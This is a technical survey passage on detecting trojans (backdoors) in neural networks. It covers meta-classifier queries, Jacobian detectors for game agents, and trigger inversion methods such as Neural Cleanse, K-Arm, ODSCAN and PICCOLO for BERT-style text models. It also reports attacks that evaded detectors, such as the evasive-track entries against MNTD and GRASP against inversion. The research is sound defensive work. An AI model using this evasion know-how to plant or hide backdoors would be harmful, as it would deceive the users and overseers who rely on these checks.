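Two academic methods learn suitable inputs, called queries, from labelled models. Soheil Kolouri and colleagues published universal litmus patterns in 2020, and Xiaojun Xu and colleagues published MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) in 2021. According to Mazeika and colleagues, both methods optimise the queries together with a small classifier that takes the models' outputs as input.

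Suppose a team has *N* labelled image classifiers, *f*₁ to *f*_N, where *y*ᵢ is 1 if model *i* is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The team starts with *k* queries, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, which could be images of random noise. Each model returns a list of class scores for each query, and the team joins the lists into one vector per model. With ten queries and a network that tells ten digits apart, the vector has 100 numbers. A classifier *g* converts the vector into a probability that the model is trojaned. Training searches for the queries and the classifier parameters that minimise

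(1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ(*g*(*f*ᵢ(*x*₁), …, *f*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)), *y*ᵢ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy penalty for one model.

Each training step calculates how the average penalty would change with each parameter of *g* and each pixel of each query, then adjusts the parameters and pixels to lower the penalty. The labelled models stay fixed. The queries gradually become images to which clean and trojaned models respond differently, though the images might look meaningless to a person.

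After training, the team freezes the queries. To test a new model, it runs the model on all *k* queries and passes the resulting vector to *g*. This is fast and needs only the new model's outputs, so it could work on a model that a company offers online without releasing the weights. Training is more demanding because it requires gradients through every labelled model.

### MNTD's record at NeurIPS 2022

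MNTD did poorly as a baseline in the NeurIPS 2022 challenge, with an AUROC of only 0.634 in the detection track. Mazeika and colleagues also adapted the classifier's output for the tracks on identifying targets and triggers. MNTD named the correct target label for 28.6% of the trojaned networks, compared with about 6% for guessing and 98.6% for the winning team, so the responses contained some information about the target. Its predicted trigger patches had an intersection over union of 5.5% with the true patches, compared with 28.4% for the winner.

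The winning entries in the evasive track reduced MNTD's detection to chance, even though the server trained it on trojaned networks from the same entry it was tested on. For each entry, the server mixed the 200 trojaned networks with held-out clean ones, split them into five parts, and repeatedly trained MNTD on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Mazeika and colleagues knew of no earlier attack that had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions. In the final round, which used trojans made with one of the winning entries' methods, MNTD had an AUROC of 0.498, while the Indiana group's classifier, which worked directly on the weights, had an AUROC of 1.00 on the same networks.

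A query can expose a trojan if it resembles the trigger closely enough to activate the trojan, or if planting the trojan changed how the model responds to other inputs. The organisers had suppressed both effects by keeping each trojaned network similar to clean ones and training it to ignore wrong triggers.

Queries learned from the training networks have almost no chance of containing a new network's trigger. A random black-and-white patch of five by five pixels has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible arrangements at a single position, and each network's patch had its own size and position. The queries would work better against attackers who reused similar triggers, because training could then make the queries resemble those triggers.

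*Tracks* describes a simpler baseline that uses random triggers as queries instead of learning them. It puts the triggers on ordinary images, averages the network's predicted probabilities and computes the entropy of the average, which is high when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. The detector treats low entropy as a sign of a trojan. If a clean ten-class network gives each class an average probability of 0.10, the entropy is 2.30. If half of the random triggers activate a trojan in that network, the target class's average rises to 0.55, the other classes fall to 0.05 each, and the entropy drops to 1.68. The detector misses a trojan that responds only to its exact trigger, because the entropy stays at 2.30.

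Entrants in the evasive track could exploit the way the organisers scored this detector. Their goal was a low AUROC, so they gained by pushing it below 0.5, even though a defender could turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8 by reversing the detector's scores. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and report that the winning attacks still beat the baseline attacks once it is taken into account.

### How an agent's outputs change with its inputs

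TrojAI teams got better results by measuring more than a model's final answer. SRI's public code, *Trinity TrojAI*, follows a general recipe of computing features from a model and some clean images, then passing those features to a classifier. For game-playing agents, SRI and Boston University researchers replaced the images with game situations and used derivatives as the features.

The lava agents output a score for each possible action and a value, which is the agent's estimate of how well the game will go from its current position. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for discrepancies in how an agent evaluates what it observes when choosing an action. According to Reese and colleagues, the method computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that give the rate at which each output changes when each input changes slightly.

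For example, one input might represent lava in the square ahead. In a clean agent, the derivative of the "move forward" score with respect to this input might be −3, so a slightly stronger lava signal makes the agent less likely to move forward. The derivative of the value might also be negative. In a trojaned agent, both derivatives might be close to zero. Reese and colleagues show a real example in which some of a clean agent's inputs counted against walking into lava, while none of a trojaned agent's inputs did in the same position.

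The detector needs no trigger for this. It collects clean situations and computes the Jacobian and the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in each. An agent with 100 inputs, three actions and one value output would give 400 derivatives per situation. The order of the situations has no meaning, so the classifier is a DeepSets network, whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. It can process each situation separately with the same small network, average the results, and classify the average. The researchers trained the classifier on agents labelled clean or trojaned.

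The AUROC was 0.99 in round 14, provided the detector sampled enough situations from long games, and 0.98 in round 16, where the environments were randomised and the detector was not retuned. The kind of trigger in these games may help explain this success. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) describes trojans for both lava environments, with triggers that fall within the range of observations an agent normally encounters. Clean situations may therefore be close to triggered ones, so derivatives at the clean situations could reflect the trojan's effect. A trigger that looked nothing like the normal game might affect those derivatives less.

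*Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022) used a classifier trained on Jacobians as a baseline for both text and image models, so the method is not limited to agents.

### Responses to candidate triggers

Other TrojAI detectors ran the model on inputs that already contained triggers. SRI's gradient detector, for example, is the variant of its weight-based network that uses gradients computed on triggered inputs. Its classifier's output doesn't depend on the order of the layers or the triggered inputs. The table compares this detector with the version that uses histograms of the weights. Each entry gives the AUROC followed by the cross-entropy.

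| Round | Weight histograms | Gradient histograms |
|---|---|---|
| 11, traffic signs | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.41 |
| 12, PDF malware | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.91 / 0.39 |
| 13, object detection | – | 0.51 / 0.76 |

Gradients greatly improved results in rounds 11 and 12, but the linear weight method still did better in round 11, and ICSI's weight statistics did better in round 12. Neither of these weight-based methods used triggered inputs.

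In round 13, the gradient detector was no better than chance. SRI suggests that its triggered inputs may not have activated the trojans, or that the round's varied triggers left no consistent pattern in the gradients. The first problem is a weakness of the whole approach, because a hidden test model's real trigger is unknown and the detector has to use candidates. A candidate that has no effect gives its classifier little information. SRI reached an AUROC of 0.76 in that round with a classifier trained on which objects the model confused with which in triggered images.

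TABDet, short for Task-Agnostic Backdoor Detector, is designed to work on text models for different tasks. These models give outputs of different sizes, so a classifier trained on one task's outputs cannot accept those of another. For example, a sentiment model gives one set of scores for a whole review, while a model that finds names gives a set for every word. TABDet runs each model on triggered inputs, takes the final-layer scores (the logits, before the model converts them into probabilities), and reduces them to a fixed number of quantiles.

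For example, a sentiment model with two classes produces 100 scores from 50 texts, while a name-finding model with nine labels produces 9,000 scores from 50 texts of 20 words each. A detector could sort each model's scores and keep the lowest value, the highest value, and the nine values that divide the rest into tenths. Each model would then have 11 features. If a candidate trigger makes a model unusually confident, the lowest and highest values should change.

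This lets one classifier learn from sentence classifiers, question-answering models and name finders together. That could have helped in round 9, which had few training models for each combination of task and architecture. Reese and colleagues report that TABDet detected trojans better than detectors built for a single task, but they give no AUROC for it. The listed scores for round 9 are 0.85 for SRI and 0.92 for Purdue, though SRI's score may or may not come from TABDet.

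A third detector in this group runs an image classifier on triggered images, records the activity of the classifier's neurons, and calculates how strongly each pair is correlated. It then treats strongly correlated neurons as close together and looks for loops, using a branch of mathematics called persistent homology.

For example, suppose that among four neurons, the distances from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A are all 0.3, while A and C, and B and D, are 0.5 apart. The method connects neurons in order of distance. At 0.3, the four connections form a loop with a gap in the middle. At 0.5, A connects to C and B connects to D, which fills the gap and ends the loop. A loop that lasts over a wider range of distances is less likely to be due to noise.

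The SRI team and its partners found long-lasting loops that distinguished trojaned networks from clean ones. In a trojaned ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, such a loop directly linked neurons in an early layer to neurons in a late one. This may mean that the trigger's signal bypasses much of the processing that ordinary images go through. In trojaned versions of the text model BERT, the team observed a similar effect in the attention mechanism, which concentrated on the trigger word whatever the rest of the text was about. A detector can observe these patterns only if one of its inputs activates the trojan or comes close.

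These methods overlap with trigger inversion, because a team can use inversion to find candidate triggers and then train a classifier on the model's responses to them. Litmus patterns also overlap with inversion, and *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* describes them as learning a trigger pattern and a classifier at the same time. However, a litmus pattern is optimised to separate a whole group of trojaned models from a group of clean ones, and is then reused unchanged on every new model. Inversion starts again for each model and looks for a pattern that makes that model produce a particular target. This makes inversion much slower, but it can find a trigger that appeared in none of the training models.

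### The method behind SRI's scores on the lava rounds

Reese and colleagues discuss the Jacobian detector in their chapter on trigger inversion, although they note that it does not explicitly perform inversion. The chapter ends with a table of inversion results from 17 rounds, which lists teams but not methods. In that table, SRI has an AUROC of 1.00 in both lava rounds, with a cross-entropy of 0.11 in round 14 and 0.06 in round 16.

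These scores very probably come from the Jacobian detector or a later version of it. It is the only detector for game-playing agents that SRI describes in the chapter, and its reported AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.98 are close to those in the table. SRI's weight-based network scored lower in round 14, and its results are in a separate table in another chapter.

The remaining gap could reflect different submissions. The 0.98 is for "rev1" of round 16, which probably means an early release of the training data. NIST released that data in stages, and according to Majurski, the leaderboard recorded which release was available at the time of each submission. A later SRI detector could therefore have been trained on more agents. NIST's analysis of the round also included four SRI detectors with an average AUROC of 0.979 and an average cross-entropy of 0.26, so the entry in the table was much better than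 SRI's typical one.

The table has other doubtful entries besides the lava rounds. It includes SRI's results on Android malware (0.99) and botnet traffic (0.71), but the chapter describes no SRI method for reconstructing triggers in either kind of model. SRI's gradient detector does depend on candidate triggers, but it is in the chapter on weight analysis.

Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. This is still true, but only just, after a correction that removes the two lava rounds and the Android malware and botnet traffic rounds. The count falls from 17 to 13, out of about 23 detection rounds, including the later ones without official numbers. The remaining 13 all involve images or text, so the table no longer provides evidence that inversion works on game-playing agents or security software, and inversion looks less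 general than the original list suggests.

The count of first places also changes. In round 14, the Jacobian detector and the linear weight classifier both had an AUROC of 1.00, so response and weight features both deserve credit. Round 16 is less clear. In NIST's analysis, five detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers averaged 0.999 and had a lower average cross-entropy than SRI's four, but the Purdue group's part of the inversion chapter does not cover agents.

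Perspecta-PurdueRutgers is best known for reconstructing triggers through inversion, but the detector it submitted for object-detection models in January 2023 looks like another classifier trained on a model's responses. Reese and colleagues list its adjustable settings, which included the number of samples and the amount of noise for a Jacobian, and the number and depth of trees for gradient boosting.

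## Reconstructing triggers in image models and scoring them

Trigger inversion searches each model separately, so it needs only a few clean images and no labelled collection of other models. If a very small pattern can make the model produce some target, the model probably has a trojan.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Most of TrojAI's inversion methods for images build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which treats a trojan as a shortcut to the attacker's target label. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every image as a speed limit sign takes a large change to each image. If the classifier has a trojan that responds to a yellow square, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that gives every image the target label is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers usually keep small to avoid notice.

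Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with a pattern, Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask, *m*, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask controls how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the image and 200 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.25 gives a brightness of 125. A value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and 1 overwrites it. Real triggers usually overwrite pixels completely, but allowing values in between lets the search adjust the mask gradually by following gradients.

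For a given label *t*, the detector looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy penalty when the model *f* fails to assign label *t* to the altered image. In the second, |*m*| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight λ sets the balance between a trigger that works and a trigger that is small. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up with label *t*.

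The defender does not know the target, so the detector repeats the search for every label. A ten-class model gives ten candidate triggers, and the detector then checks whether one is unusually small. It measures this with an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the sizes and their median. The factor of 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.

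Suppose the ten triggers have sizes of 95, 102, 98, 110, 91, 105, 99, 100, 97 and 22. The median size is 98.5. The median distance from it is 3.5, which multiplied by 1.4826 gives 5.19. The last label's trigger is 76.5 below the median size, so its index is 76.5/5.19, or 14.7. Wang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a trojan, so the detector flags the model and identifies the last label as the target. The trigger of size 110 has an index of 2.2, but the detector ignores it because only unusually small triggers count.

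The median is useful here because one extreme value hardly affects it. The trigger of size 22 lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, so it would be only about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. All the trojaned networks had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The index was less precise at identifying the target label. In a network that recognises the faces of 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 other labels. The threshold would flag about that many by chance, since roughly 2.3% of normally distributed values, or 29 of 1,283, lie more than two standard deviations below the median.

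The reconstructed triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they were not exact copies of the originals. One attacker's trigger was a white square of 576 pixels, while its reconstruction had a total mask value of 171. In another network, the original covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction had a mask value of 311 and was in a different part of the image. The search finds the smallest trigger that activates the trojan, which may differ from the one the attacker planned.

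Researchers still use this score as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack on image models, includes a Neural Cleanse test with an anomaly score based on the median absolute deviation.

### Choosing which label to search next

Neural Cleanse is slow on models with many labels. Its search of the face-recognition network took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all of them. Class-conditional triggers make the search much longer, because the detector has to try every pair of a victim class (the class the trigger works on) and a target. A model with 23 classes has 506 pairs. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish a 23-class model from TrojAI's round 2 in 15 hours. NIST allowed 24 hours for all 144 test models in that round, or an average of ten minutes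 each.

Wang and colleagues suggested pausing every search early and continuing only for the labels with the smallest triggers so far. Shen and colleagues found that this often discards the target label. In one trojaned model with 14 classes, the target label's trigger was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a detector that kept only the five labels with the smallest triggers would have missed it.

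K-Arm, the method that Shen and colleagues developed at Purdue and Rutgers, keeps every label in play. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler who has to choose which of several slot machines to play next. Here each "arm" is a label, or a pair of victim and target, and playing it means spending a little more time shrinking its trigger. K-Arm first gives every arm two short turns. After that, it picks a random arm 30% of the time and otherwise picks the arm with the highest value of

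*A* = (*S*₁ − *S*)/*T* + β/*S*

where *S*₁ is the size of the first working trigger for that arm, *S* is the current size, *T* is the time spent on it so far, and β is 100,000. The first term rewards triggers that have been shrinking quickly, and the second rewards triggers that are already small. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise a shrinking trigger and contradicts its own explanation.)

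Suppose that after 20 seconds of work on each label, the trigger for label A has shrunk from 20,000 to 8,000 and the trigger for label B from 6,000 to 5,000. Label A scores 600 + 12.5 = 612.5, and label B scores 50 + 20 = 70. K-Arm continues with A, although its trigger is still larger. If A's trigger later stops shrinking, its first term falls as the time adds up, and another label takes over. The random choices give a label that started badly another chance.

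Shen and colleagues followed this process on 100 trojaned models from each of the first four rounds. The true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models after the first two turns, and in around 90% by the end.

K-Arm leaves most searches unfinished, so it lacks the full set of trigger sizes needed to compute an anomaly index. Instead, it flags a model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size. Shen and colleagues set this threshold at 300 for TrojAI's models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection.

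A quick screening step removes unpromising arms before the search begins. Like the final-layer test by Fields and colleagues, it relies on a trojaned model associating the target with ordinary features of other classes, but it looks for the effect in the model's scores on clean images. It keeps a label only if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images, and a pair only if the target's score is that high for at least 90% of the victim's images. In ImageNet models, this reduced 1,000 labels to about 20. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse.

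### Triggers that nobody planted

A small pattern that changes a model's answer does not prove that someone planted a trojan. Sticking a dog's nose on pictures of cats may be enough to make a clean classifier call them dogs. Patterns like this are called natural triggers. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), for example, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the "airplane" class of an everyday-object classifier looked like a real aeroplane.

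More computing time does not solve this problem. Shen and colleagues suggest that exhaustive methods did worse partly because they kept optimising triggers for clean labels until they found small natural ones. According to Reese and colleagues, natural triggers are especially common in models trained without protection against adversarial examples, such as those in round 2.

K-Arm uses symmetry to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. If two traffic signs differ only in their central symbol, one small pattern can turn the first into the second, and another can do the reverse. A planted trojan usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches each pair in both directions and divides the forward score *A* by the reverse score. Forward and reverse scores of 300 and 280 give a ratio of about 1.1, which suggests a natural trigger, while scores of 300 and 30 give a ratio of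 10, which suggests a trojan.

The table shows what each part of K-Arm contributed in rounds 2 to 4. Shen and colleagues ran these tests on NIST's training models and left out trojans that use Instagram-style filters.

| Method | Models classified correctly | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 32,000 |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry | 89% | 278 |

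K-Arm's way of choosing labels made it about 18 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, and screening sped it up by about another factor of 13. The symmetry check raised accuracy by 11 percentage points and took about two more minutes per model.

Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, tests whether a trigger found by some other detector is natural. It compares the features that the trigger adds with those that already distinguish the two classes involved. Reese and colleagues give the example of two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose. Putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex gives a picture of Brian, and vice versa. A trigger that turns Alex into Brian by changing the nose is therefore just the natural difference between them.

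Ex-Ray makes these swaps inside the network. Using clean pictures of the victim and target classes, it searches one late layer for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the activity between the two classes also swaps the model's predictions, in both directions. It then does the same for pictures of the victim class with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural.

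Suppose neurons 3, 8, 12 and 20 distinguish two kinds of sign. A trigger that works through neurons 3, 8 and 12 adds only features that a real sign of the target class would have, so it is probably natural. A trigger that works through neurons 41 and 57 uses features that neither kind of sign normally has, so it is probably planted.

Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 17–41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2–15% for an SRI detector. Ex-Ray can only remove false alarms, so it helps most when the first detector raises many. An attacker could try to evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles a real difference between the two classes.

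### Better candidates

Other methods improve the search itself. PixelBackdoor, which Guanhong Tao and colleagues at Purdue published in 2022, optimises the change to each pixel directly, without a mask. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using two tanh functions to represent the trigger, which makes the optimisation smoother. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. One function makes a pixel brighter and the other makes it darker. The search can adjust the functions' inputs freely, and the curve keeps the change to the pixel within a fixed range without a sudden cut-off.

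A search that only minimises the number of changed pixels may return specks scattered over the image, while a planted patch is normally a single piece. TopoTrigger, from SRI's team, adds a penalty for the number of disconnected pieces, so one compact patch scores better than scattered specks with the same effect. It calculates the penalty with persistent homology, which the team also used to look for loops among neurons.

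TopoTrigger also searches each model several times, with a penalty that makes each new trigger differ from earlier ones in shape and colour. This raises the chance that one candidate resembles the real trigger, particularly when the target is unknown. The method then feeds measurements of all the candidates into a classifier trained on labelled models, which K-Arm doesn't need. Reese and colleagues report that both penalties improved detection and that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

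### Scores in the first four rounds

Reese and colleagues report the following results for trigger inversion in TrojAI's first four rounds, all on traffic-sign classifiers. Each entry gives the AUROC, then the cross-entropy.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| 3 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
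| 4 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |

Purdue's scores hardly changed, although the rounds became harder. Shen and colleagues report almost the same figures for K-Arm on the leaderboard. When they wrote their paper, it ranked first there in rounds 1 and 3 and second in rounds 2 and 4. On the same test models, ABS had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.70, and Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four rounds.

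Purdue's scores are also close to those of a detector that outputs only two probabilities, 0.91 and 0.09. If it were right about 91% of both the clean and the trojaned models, it would have an AUROC of 0.91 and a cross-entropy of 0.30. This fits a method that ends by comparing the smallest trigger's size with a fixed threshold. Such a method can be very accurate, but its outputs give little indication of which classifications are doubtful.

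The Indiana team's detector ranked the round 2 models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, so it must have assigned almost no probability to the correct answer for many of them.

### Object detectors

Inversion is much harder for an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. The TrojAI trojans in these models could make an object get the wrong label, disappear or seem to move, or could make the model detect the trigger itself as an object. The defender therefore doesn't know which object the trigger affects, where the trigger has to be, or where the resulting box will appear. A 300-by-300-pixel image contains about two billion rectangles, so the defender cannot check every combination.

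Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Purdue, designed ODSCAN for this problem. An object detector proposes many more boxes than it outputs. SSD, one of the models in TrojAI, proposes 8,732 boxes for every image, then discards those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box, which leaves about eight on average. Gradients cannot pass through these abrupt discarding steps, so ODSCAN works with the full set of proposed boxes.

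ODSCAN also treats the background as a class, so all the trojan effects become a change of label for some proposed box. If a trigger makes a zebra disappear, a box changes from "zebra" to "background". If it creates a false zebra, a box changes from "background" to "zebra", and if a zebra seems to move, both changes have happened. ODSCAN therefore doesn't need a separate search for each kind of trojan.

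**Victim and target selection.** A model with 80 classes has 6,320 pairs of victim and target, not counting the background. ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects of each class, records how strongly the model then favours every other class, and keeps the five pairs with the highest average scores. Poisoned training brings the victim class closer to the target, so even a patch that isn't the trigger tends to push the model towards the target. Pairs of naturally similar classes can also score highly, so this step only chooses which pairs to search.

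**Dynamic box selection.** For each of the five pairs, ODSCAN searches for a trigger near the victim object, because Cheng and colleagues found that most triggers work at close range. The search minimises

Σᵢ *B*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ · ℓ(*t*, box *i*)

where ℓ is the penalty for failing to give box *i* the target label *t*. *B*ᵢ is 1 for boxes that largely coincide with the victim object and −1 for the rest, so the search changes the labels near the object and leaves others alone. If the victim is the background, the boxes away from the object get the 1 instead.

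The remaining factor, *c*ᵢ, weights each box. During a short warm-up, it is 1 for every box. The thousands of boxes that will never change label dominate the search, but the model's confidence in the target class begins to rise for a few others. ODSCAN then sets *c*ᵢ to the model's current confidence that the box belongs to the target class. A box with a confidence of 0.20 now counts 200 times as much as one with 0.001, so the search concentrates on boxes that the trojan can affect. In an example from the paper, the loss fell only slightly during 20 passes of warm-up and then dropped steeply.

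**Polygon-shaped masks.** Many trojans in round 13 reacted only to a trigger of the right shape. Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a model whose trigger was a grey triangle. Even though they gave it the target and the trigger's position and size, it produced a pattern that did not look like the triangle and rarely worked.

ODSCAN therefore restricts the trigger to polygons. It starts with a square whose sides are typically 5–10% of the image's width and cuts each corner off with a straight line. Two numbers set the position of each cut, so eight numbers describe the whole outline, which can be a triangle, a rectangle or a trapezium, among other shapes. If the cut at the first corner meets the sides at distances *x*₁ and *y*₁ from the corner, the pixel at (*x*, *y*) stays in the trigger when

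*y*₁*x* + *x*₁*y* − *x*₁*y*₁ > 0.

With cuts of four pixels along each side, the left-hand side is −8 at pixel (1, 1), which the cut removes, and 8 at pixel (3, 3), which stays.

This strict rule has no useful gradient, because moving the line slightly leaves most pixels unchanged. ODSCAN replaces it with a smooth one, tanh(γ*v*)/2 + 0.5, where *v* is the left-hand side and γ controls how sharp the edge is. With γ = 10, *v* = 0.1 gives 0.88 and *v* = −0.1 gives 0.12. ODSCAN multiplies the results for the four corners together, then multiplies the outline by an ordinary mask so that it can represent shapes that are not simple polygons. For the grey triangle, the reconstructed trigger closely matched the original and worked on every test image.

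**Final scoring.** Clean object detectors also have natural triggers, some of which work more than half the time. Attack success rate alone cannot separate these from planted triggers, because many of ODSCAN's imperfect reconstructions of planted triggers work only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN flags a model if a trigger has an attack success rate of at least 0.6 and the model's confidence in the false label is at least 0.8. In a comparison of five triggers of each kind, confidence averaged over 0.95 for planted triggers and about 0.8 for natural ones. The natural average is right at the cut-off, so ODSCAN needs both tests. Adding the confidence test raised accuracy by more than 8% on a sample of 24 models.

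These savings brought ODSCAN within round 10's limit of ten minutes per model. Round 10 used two architectures, SSD and Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO, a public image collection. On models of this kind, ODSCAN took about four minutes for SSD and seven minutes for Faster R-CNN, while Neural Cleanse took about five days for SSD and seven days for Faster R-CNN. PixelBackdoor was about as slow as Neural Cleanse. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the difference to ODSCAN searching five pairs instead of all of them. ABS was nearly as fast as ODSCAN because it also narrows its search, but it classified only 56–61% of the COCO models correctly.

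Over all the training models from rounds 10 and 13, ODSCAN detected 95% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. The older methods classified at most 62% of the models correctly, even though Cheng and colleagues chose the most favourable threshold for each method. On the leaderboard, ODSCAN had an AUROC of 0.951 and a cross-entropy of 0.21 in round 10. It came first in round 13, with an AUROC of 0.926 and a cross-entropy of 0.28.

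It came second in round 10, behind an entry with an AUROC of 0.963. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this entry combined inversion with a meta-classifier, but Reese and colleagues identify it as a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group.

### Naming the target and finding the trigger at NeurIPS 2022

In TrojAI, a reconstructed trigger was only a means of classifying the model. The NeurIPS 2022 challenge scored the reconstruction itself in two tracks, each with 1,000 test networks that all had trojans. Mazeika and colleagues report the following results. The last column shows how well the predicted trigger patch matched the real one in position and shape, measured as the area the two patches share as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

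| Entry | Correct target label | Overlap with the trigger patch |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| ABS (baseline) | 41.6% | – |
| MNTD (baseline) | 28.6% | 5.5% |

PurdueRutgers combined parts of K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion, but only as part of their methods, and Mazeika and colleagues do not say how much it contributed. Teams had 500 labelled training networks in each track, so unlike the baselines' developers, they could tune their searches to these particular trojans.

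The winners identified the target almost perfectly but scored much lower on overlap with the trigger patch. Small position errors greatly reduce the overlap score for small patches. If a team predicts a five-by-five-pixel patch with the right size and shape but places it two pixels too far right and two too low, the predicted and real patches share 9 of the 41 pixels they cover together, or 22%. HRI's predicted patches touched the real ones most of the time.

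A detector can also identify the target label without finding the trigger. Any pattern that produces the target label unusually easily reveals that label, even if the pattern is in the wrong place. Exness got 95.5% of the labels right with a trigger overlap of only 11.1%. A reconstructed trigger is therefore better evidence of what a trojan does than of what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### What inversion assumes about the trigger

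The main assumptions, according to Reese and colleagues, are that the trigger is consistent across inputs and that it is small. Wang and colleagues tested how small it has to be. On German traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped working when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. In the face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it still detected triggers covering 39% of the image. Inputs to that network need larger changes to be classified as a clean label, so a large trigger can still stand out.

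Neural Cleanse also assumes that most labels are clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate trojans for more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs, the anomaly index became unreliable. The search still found a working trigger for every target, all smaller than those for clean labels, but there were too many small triggers for them to count as outliers. K-Arm's fixed size limit avoids this problem, but someone has to choose a suitable limit for each kind of image.

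Another difficulty Reese and colleagues list is that several triggers can have the same target. This may matter less for detection than for removal. Wang and colleagues gave one label nine triggers in different parts of the image, and a single run found only one. Finding one is enough to flag the model, but a defender who removed only that trigger would leave the other eight working.

A filter changes each pixel in a way that depends on the original image, so the trigger has no fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that earlier methods miss such triggers because they look for a fixed pattern in the pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, also searches the features inside the network, where inputs with the trigger share a pattern even if their pixels do not. According to Reese and colleagues, it detected trojans with 93%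 accuracy across several image collections and types of attack.

The search must also be able to reach the trigger. Most trojans react to patterns close to the real trigger, so a partly correct candidate already has some effect, and the search can use gradients to improve it. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds near the trigger while keeping the trojan effective. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP defeated gradient-based inversion, even though the trigger could be as small and as consistent as before.

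## Reconstructing triggers and outputs in TrojAI's language models

Trigger inversion on images improves a candidate trigger by making many small changes to its pixels. Words can't be changed gradually like this, because there is no word a small step from "good" in the direction of "table".

A text model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "judgements" might become "judgement" and "s". It then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Gradients can show how to improve an embedding, but they cannot pass back through the table to show which token to choose.

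One workaround, optimising an embedding directly and then picking the nearest real word, can fail because real words occupy a tiny part of the space of possible embeddings and a model's behaviour elsewhere is largely arbitrary. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues give the example of a model from TrojAI's round 6 whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", had an attack success rate of only 25%.

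Text also has its own natural triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to classify a review as positive. This behavior is correct, so a detector has to exclude such words.

### PICCOLO

PICCOLO, developed at Purdue and Rutgers, replaces the choice of a word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. If word *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and embedding *e*ᵢ, the model receives the mixture

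*e* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the current probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mixture is (0.8, 0.3). A small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the mixture, so the search can follow gradients again. For words of several tokens, PICCOLO uses further matrix multiplications to turn the word probabilities into a mixture for each token. An ordinary word has a probability of 1 for itself and 0 for every other word, so the converted model processes normal sentences exactly as the original did.

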